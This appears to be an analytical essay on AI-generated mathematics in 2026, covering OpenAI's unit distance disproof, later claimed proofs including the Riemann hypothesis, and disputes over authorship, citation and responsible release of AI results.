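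Mathematicians who use AI models every day still spend a lot of time checking the models' arguments. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, described giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

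Litt observed that AI goes through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. He called the AI's approach a vast expansion of the attention that mathematical problems receive, and did not consider it illegitimate. But this approach makes a single success harder to interpret, because the solved problems on a long list are likely to be the ones that happened to suit the AI, and a famous problem can be among them.

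The disproof shows that a model can produce a proof good enough for a top journal without help while working on it. One theorem cannot show how often a model will succeed, what each success costs or which other problems models can solve.

### What "general-purpose" covers

OpenAI's second claim was that a general-purpose model had found the proof without specialized training or search tools. Newport took this seriously. Most earlier AI results in mathematics had come from language models combined with elaborate outside tools, and he thought the real technical news was that written reasoning alone had been enough.

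Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the model worked or how it was trained. There were no results on other benchmarks and no information on its hallucination rate or running cost. OpenAI's statement also doesn't rule out extensive training on mathematics. A model can be general-purpose in the sense that nobody built it for mathematics and still be much better at mathematics than at other work.

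Newport compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results were in mathematics and coding, the areas best suited to language models. If the model were brilliant in a more general way, he argued, the company would have shown it solving problems that bring in large revenues. But an open mathematical problem makes a good public demonstration because there is no published answer for the model to copy and outsiders can check what it produces. Few commercial tasks have both advantages. So neither the choice of a mathematical problem nor the result shows how strong the model was in other areas.

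### Gowers's bet

In the companion paper, Gowers bet that progress in AI mathematics would not plateau soon, assuming that models would keep getting cheaper to run for a given level of ability. He also expected AI to soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

Major results followed within months:

| Date (2026) | Result | Produced by | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
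| July | Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude | Counterexample |
| 1 August | Ten problems, including the first non-sofic group | OpenAI's Astra model | Examples and proofs |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI's AI | Proof |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI's AI | Refutation |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude | Proof |

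Fortune (2026) included the disproofs of the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture in a series of AI breakthroughs. The Jacobian conjecture concerned when a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials.

The August results affected specialists more directly. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote that he had spent a couple of years in graduate school on one of the ten problems. Another concerned multicolour Ramsey numbers. If every pair of n points is joined by a line in one of k colours, the Ramsey number is the smallest n that guarantees a triangle with all its sides the same colour. For two colours it is 6. Astra proved that this number grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

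Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous AI results so far had been examples or counterexamples. He doubted that models have a special talent for finding these. He thought it more likely that they benefit from knowing a great deal of mathematics and being able to keep trying after many failures, which suits certain ways of searching for an example, such as trying standard objects or choosing one at random.

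Other searches branch so much that nobody can explore every path. They require what Gowers called a "nose", a sense of which approach is making progress. He often got replies from ChatGPT 5.6 Pro claiming to have reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without visible progress. Published proofs leave out such dead ends, so models have little material to learn the skill from. He also reported that experts were commonly amazed at first, then decided on closer inspection that the approach was not all that novel and that a person could have found it with a small hint. By his own account, then, the second half of his bet was not yet clearly won.

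Some people took this as a verdict against AI. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticized The Decoder for presenting Gowers as a sceptic, although he expected models to keep improving very quickly. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* made a real sceptical case in August 2026, arguing that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

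The autumn results are much harder to explain away. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method can do it unless P equals NP. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the AI invented a completely new construction for its proof.

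The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The refutation also disproves SETH, a stronger hypothesis that the earlier theorem about finding the furthest pair of points depends on.

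The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is in effect the claim that the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Claude's Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long. A day after the proof's release, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

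### The May objections in December

Gowers won his bet in about six months. The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were proved true, so AI can settle famous problems by proving conjectures as well as by finding counterexamples.

The Riemann proof also answers much of the concern about long lists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for three decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could have singled it out afterwards for being easy. Before this proof, he said, one could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He added that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

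The unit distance proof, however, remains the clearer example of AI autonomy. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, described him as proving it with Claude's assistance, but also thought people would remember this as the moment AI overtook humans in mathematics. The Riemann proof cannot show how much of the work Claude could have done alone.

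Wood's objection is weaker now, because so many successes rule out a single lucky run. But the failure rate is still unknown. After the August announcement, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he gave no number in the remark quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was part of a release of more than 700 papers on 6 October. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found groundbreaking ideas in the papers but wrote that some were wrong.

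Formal proofs reduce this problem where they exist. In November, Aaronson observed that nobody had yet retracted an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had been withdrawn.

Bloom's point about human work has become more important. People condensed the unit distance proof to four pages in a couple of weeks. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expected mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

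This also makes it hard to apply a stricter test that Gowers set in August. He would be confident that AI had cleared the remaining hurdle if it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain finite space without any three on a line. That solution greatly improved the earlier bounds with an unexpected method, and other mathematicians then found many uses for the method. The Unique Games proof may be of this kind, if Moshkovitz is right about its construction. Nobody can say whether the Riemann proof is also of this kind until people understand it.

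AI had also hardly changed some large parts of mathematics. Litt noted in May that many number theorists and geometers work on long-term programs of theory, where AI had had little impact. Calegari wrote that the October papers had made almost no progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures linking number theory with the study of symmetry. He also thought that solving all of these problems would not mean having "solved number theory".

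None of these results resolves the complaint about publicity. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement. As with the unit distance proof, the commercial interest is plain but does not affect whether the Lean code is correct.

### Beyond mathematics

OpenAI's third claim is that if a model can keep a complicated argument coherent, connect distant fields and produce work that survives expert scrutiny, those abilities are also useful in biology, physics, materials science, engineering and medicine. This is plausible, but it doesn't address how people would check the model's answers in those fields. OpenAI called mathematics a clear test of reasoning because its problems are precise and experts can check the proofs. For the same reason, success in mathematics is an uncertain guide to fields where checking an answer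 takes several months of laboratory work.

Newport warned against ambitious generalizations from mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky is far more alarmed about AI but makes a similar distinction. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in which he includes improving AI itself.

In cryptography, a field close to mathematics, one can test an answer. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described how its Mythos Preview model and one researcher had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review.

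Biology is a harder case. In November, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes general-purpose models that designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs attached to their targets. This is evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond mathematics. But specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and only laboratory tests could show which designs worked.

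OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on the use of agents by the company's own staff in AI research. It estimates that in October the agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

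How much time this saves depends on how long checking takes. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks that would each take them three hours, then spend half an hour checking each result. At a success rate of 23%, the agents save 69 hours of work and checking takes 50, for a net gain of 19 hours. At 46%, the net gain is 88 hours, more than four times as much for twice the success rate. But if each check takes an hour and a half, checking takes 12 hours more than the agents save, even at 46%.

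In mathematics, Lean can check a proof's steps in almost no time, so a model that usually fails can still be very useful. In most other research, a high failure rate is a much bigger problem. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and cover only tasks that its researchers chose to hand over to the agents. Measuring acceleration would require comparing how long whole projects take with and without the agents.

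## Authorship, citation and publication

OpenAI published the disproof on its website, in a paper that lists "OpenAI" as its only author. The nine outside mathematicians signed their companion paper and posted it on arXiv, an online repository for research papers. Will Sawin also posted his paper with the exponent 1.014 there, as its sole author.

Sawin credited the disproof to Lijie Chen, who used the model, and to Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who checked the proof. OpenAI's paper mentions only "internal human researchers and mathematicians".

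### Why the paper names no people

In the comments on *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Bill Gasarch suggested that perhaps all three should have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck objected there that the disproof was "truly an openai-wide achievement". He argued that building a model that can produce such a result takes a lot of work, so it was inappropriate to single out the "humans at the end of the funnel". Gasarch deferred to him because Bubeck works on AI at OpenAI. Some readers were not persuaded and asked for the names of everyone involved.

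Three days later Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, sided with Bubeck in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He compared OpenAI's paper with one that verified the Higgs boson. The Higgs paper's author line lists only "ATLAS Collaboration", but nearly three thousand names follow at the end. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should also list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author. This seems right, and it weakens Bubeck's defence, because if hundreds of people deserve credit, the paper should name them instead of listing no authors.

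Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. OpenAI's paper is compatible with this rule because its author is the company, not the model. But readers can't tell from a company name which person understands the proof and will take responsibility for it.

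Fortnow would treat a model as a tool once the public can use it. In his view, anyone who then solves a problem with it should disclose its role but need not add OpenAI as a co-author. By that rule, Liam Price needs no co-author for the proof he got from a public model in April with a single prompt, but OpenAI is the author of the unit distance proof because nobody outside the company could use the model. One reader suggested crediting whoever wrote the prompt, and another replied that an AI had also written the prompt.

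### No known journal publication

According to a summary on Particle.news, OpenAI's researchers and outside mathematicians had submitted the work to academic journals. The submission is unconfirmed, since the summary named no journal and the sentence reporting it also included the unsupported claim that they had formalized the proof in Lean. On 27 May Fortnow still wrote about formal publication as a possibility. By December 2026 no journal had announced that it would publish OpenAI's paper.

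The theorem already has two written proofs and several Lean proofs, so a journal's approval would add little to anyone's confidence in it. But referees also ask authors to credit earlier work, and OpenAI's paper would have benefited from such a request.

### What the model left out

In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Melanie Matchett Wood objected that the AI's paper did not properly reference several closely related ideas in the literature. She explained that professional norms require mathematicians to cite earlier work whose ideas influenced their own. If someone leaves out a closely related paper, colleagues therefore assume that this person did not know it and had the idea independently. They cannot assume this of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar' with all the previous work".

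The model's own answer, which cites no publications, describes its method for building the fields as "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting". A reader learns that the method is not new, but not who developed it. People at OpenAI added the references later, and the companion paper added more:

| Earlier work | Model's answer | OpenAI's paper | Companion paper |
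|---|---|---|---|
| Golod and Shafarevich on infinite towers | Named | Cited | Cited |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna on forcing primes to split | Not named | Cited | Cited |
| Ellenberg and Venkatesh on split primes and ideal classes | Not named | Not cited | Cited |
| Lenstra's codes; Litsyn and Tsfasman's sphere packings | Not named | Not cited | Cited |
| Earlier counts of numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed CM field | Not named | Not cited | Cited |

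The nine mathematicians saw a draft before OpenAI released its paper, so the company may have added some references in response to comments like Wood's. Ellenberg and Venkatesh are the most serious omission from the final version. The companion paper's abstract names them among the sources of ideas on which the argument "relies crucially", and Sawin also credited them.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model's idea came from their article, whereas colleagues could at least ask a human author. The pigeonhole principle is a basic technique, and the model could have applied it to ideal classes without drawing on a particular source. Even if the article was in the training data, the model may not have used it.

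Wood expected the problem to spread to papers written by people. For example, a geometer who has never heard of Ellenberg and Venkatesh might get the idea of sorting ideals by class from a chatbot. The geometer would omit the citation in good faith, even if their article had shaped the chatbot's suggestion. Wood proposed no rule for such cases but urged mathematicians to agree on one.

OpenAI could have reduced the problem by using its own tools to search for related ideas before publication. GPT-5 had already proved useful for literature searches in October 2025, and a search would have taken little effort.

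### Wang's question about the social contract

In the same paper, Victor Wang asked about an "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies". The model had probably used papers on class field towers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, judging by its chain of thought. Wang wondered whether the three had foreseen that an AI might derive headline results from their work, possibly with significant financial consequences. He also asked whether mathematicians who post their papers freely on arXiv implicitly want AI to have free access to them. He did not answer either question.

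One possible reply is that open publication exists to allow free reuse. Nobody owns a theorem, so mathematicians need no permission to build on one. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna built on Golod and Shafarevich, and Sawin improved OpenAI's bound on the day it appeared. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column on the Mathematical Association of America's website, took the reuse of published ideas for granted. According to the column, the AI added the assumption that Erdős was wrong and the effort to apply known approaches until one worked, and a graduate student who had done that "would now be a celebrity".

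Fortnow would not list the mathematicians whose work was in the training data as authors, even if he could. He wrote that authors cite the people whose work they rely on, and that OpenAI's paper has a "healthy references section". This is a good answer to the question of authorship, but it depends on the references being complete, and the paper's references were incomplete.

The comparison with a graduate student also leaves out access to the model. OpenAI published the proof but did not release the model, so mathematicians whose papers had helped train it could not try it on their own problems. By August the company had announced free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). That gives something back, but the same announcement presented ten results from a model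 still in development.

### The same complaint in August

Those ten results led to a sharper dispute over credit. Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One concerned how tightly balls can be packed in very high-dimensional spaces. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a 2016 paper of his, and accused OpenAI of "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them". He thought this pointed to research misconduct.

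The other result was the first example of a non-sofic group, roughly a group that simpler groups cannot approximate well. Its key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom had co-authored in 2016 and 2019. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, believed that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's "big PR machine" for the rest. The press release had claimed that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI later corrected it. The company had been more careful in May, when its announcement said that algebraic number theorists already knew the tools well.

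Some mathematicians don't mind having their ideas reused. After OpenAI's much larger release in October, Roman Sauer found one of his favourite techniques in its solutions to two very different problems, along with two papers that had used it. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote "I am stunned" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

### Recommendations for AI companies

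The first calls for new rules were a direct response to the unit distance proof. On 8 June, Hulick (2026) wrote in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct but challenged three norms of mathematics: checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

On 29 September, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence published more detailed proposals in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group was responding to OpenAI's announcement that it had many new results, which gave no details, rather than to the May disproof. More than 600 people replied when the group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release such work.

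If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody understands the paper yet, the company should document it thoroughly and help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing nonprofit institutions, not the company, should decide who gets the money.

The recommendation on citations addresses Wood's problem most directly. Under it, companies should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model discovered the ideas independently, so nobody needs to establish what the model knew or used. If OpenAI had followed this rule in May, its paper would have cited Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

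On 6 October, a week after the group published its recommendations, OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the material released with them. The table compares the May and October releases with some of the recommendations, although OpenAI could not have known about these in May.

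| Recommendation | Unit distance proof, May | Mass release, October |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompts | Full prompt | For ten proofs |
| Summarize the reasoning | More than fifty pages | For the same ten |
| State the time and cost | Not stated | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Report failures on comparable problems | Not stated | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
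| Formalize the proof | Left to others | 42% with complete Lean proofs |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's website | OpenAI's collection on GitHub |

OpenAI documented its one May proof better than it did most of the October papers. The October release, however, included the number of problems the model was given, the kind of figure critics had found missing in May. The model produced results on about 9% of these problems, or about 6% counting only the 63% of results that OpenAI described as full solutions. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level.

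### Opposition to the releases themselves

In its first recommendation, the Advisory Group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. On 7 October, in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring this central request. It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

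The Advisory Group's request would also have ruled out the unit distance proof, since the model was unreleased. The association's boycott makes less sense for a case like that one. Nine mathematicians worked with OpenAI's proof before the announcement, so readers got a four-page version and most of the missing citations on the first day. Nobody could repeat this at the same scale for the October papers, because nine people for each of the 372 groups would mean filling 3,348 places, many requiring rare expertise. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm, with worries about peer review and the value of graduate study.

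### Limits on submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition in response to the wider increase in AI-written papers. Its program committee argued in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

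In November the public list showed 1,665 submissions, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800. A limit on submissions per author cannot stop more people from submitting. The video is a better test of understanding, because anyone submitting a proof like OpenAI's would have to find someone who can explain it.

A group of theory faculty proposed a similar approach to hiring, which Fortnow described in *How Will We Judge?* in November. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. These measures give people a reason to write fewer papers and understand them better, but don't affect a company that publishes on its own website, as OpenAI did in May.
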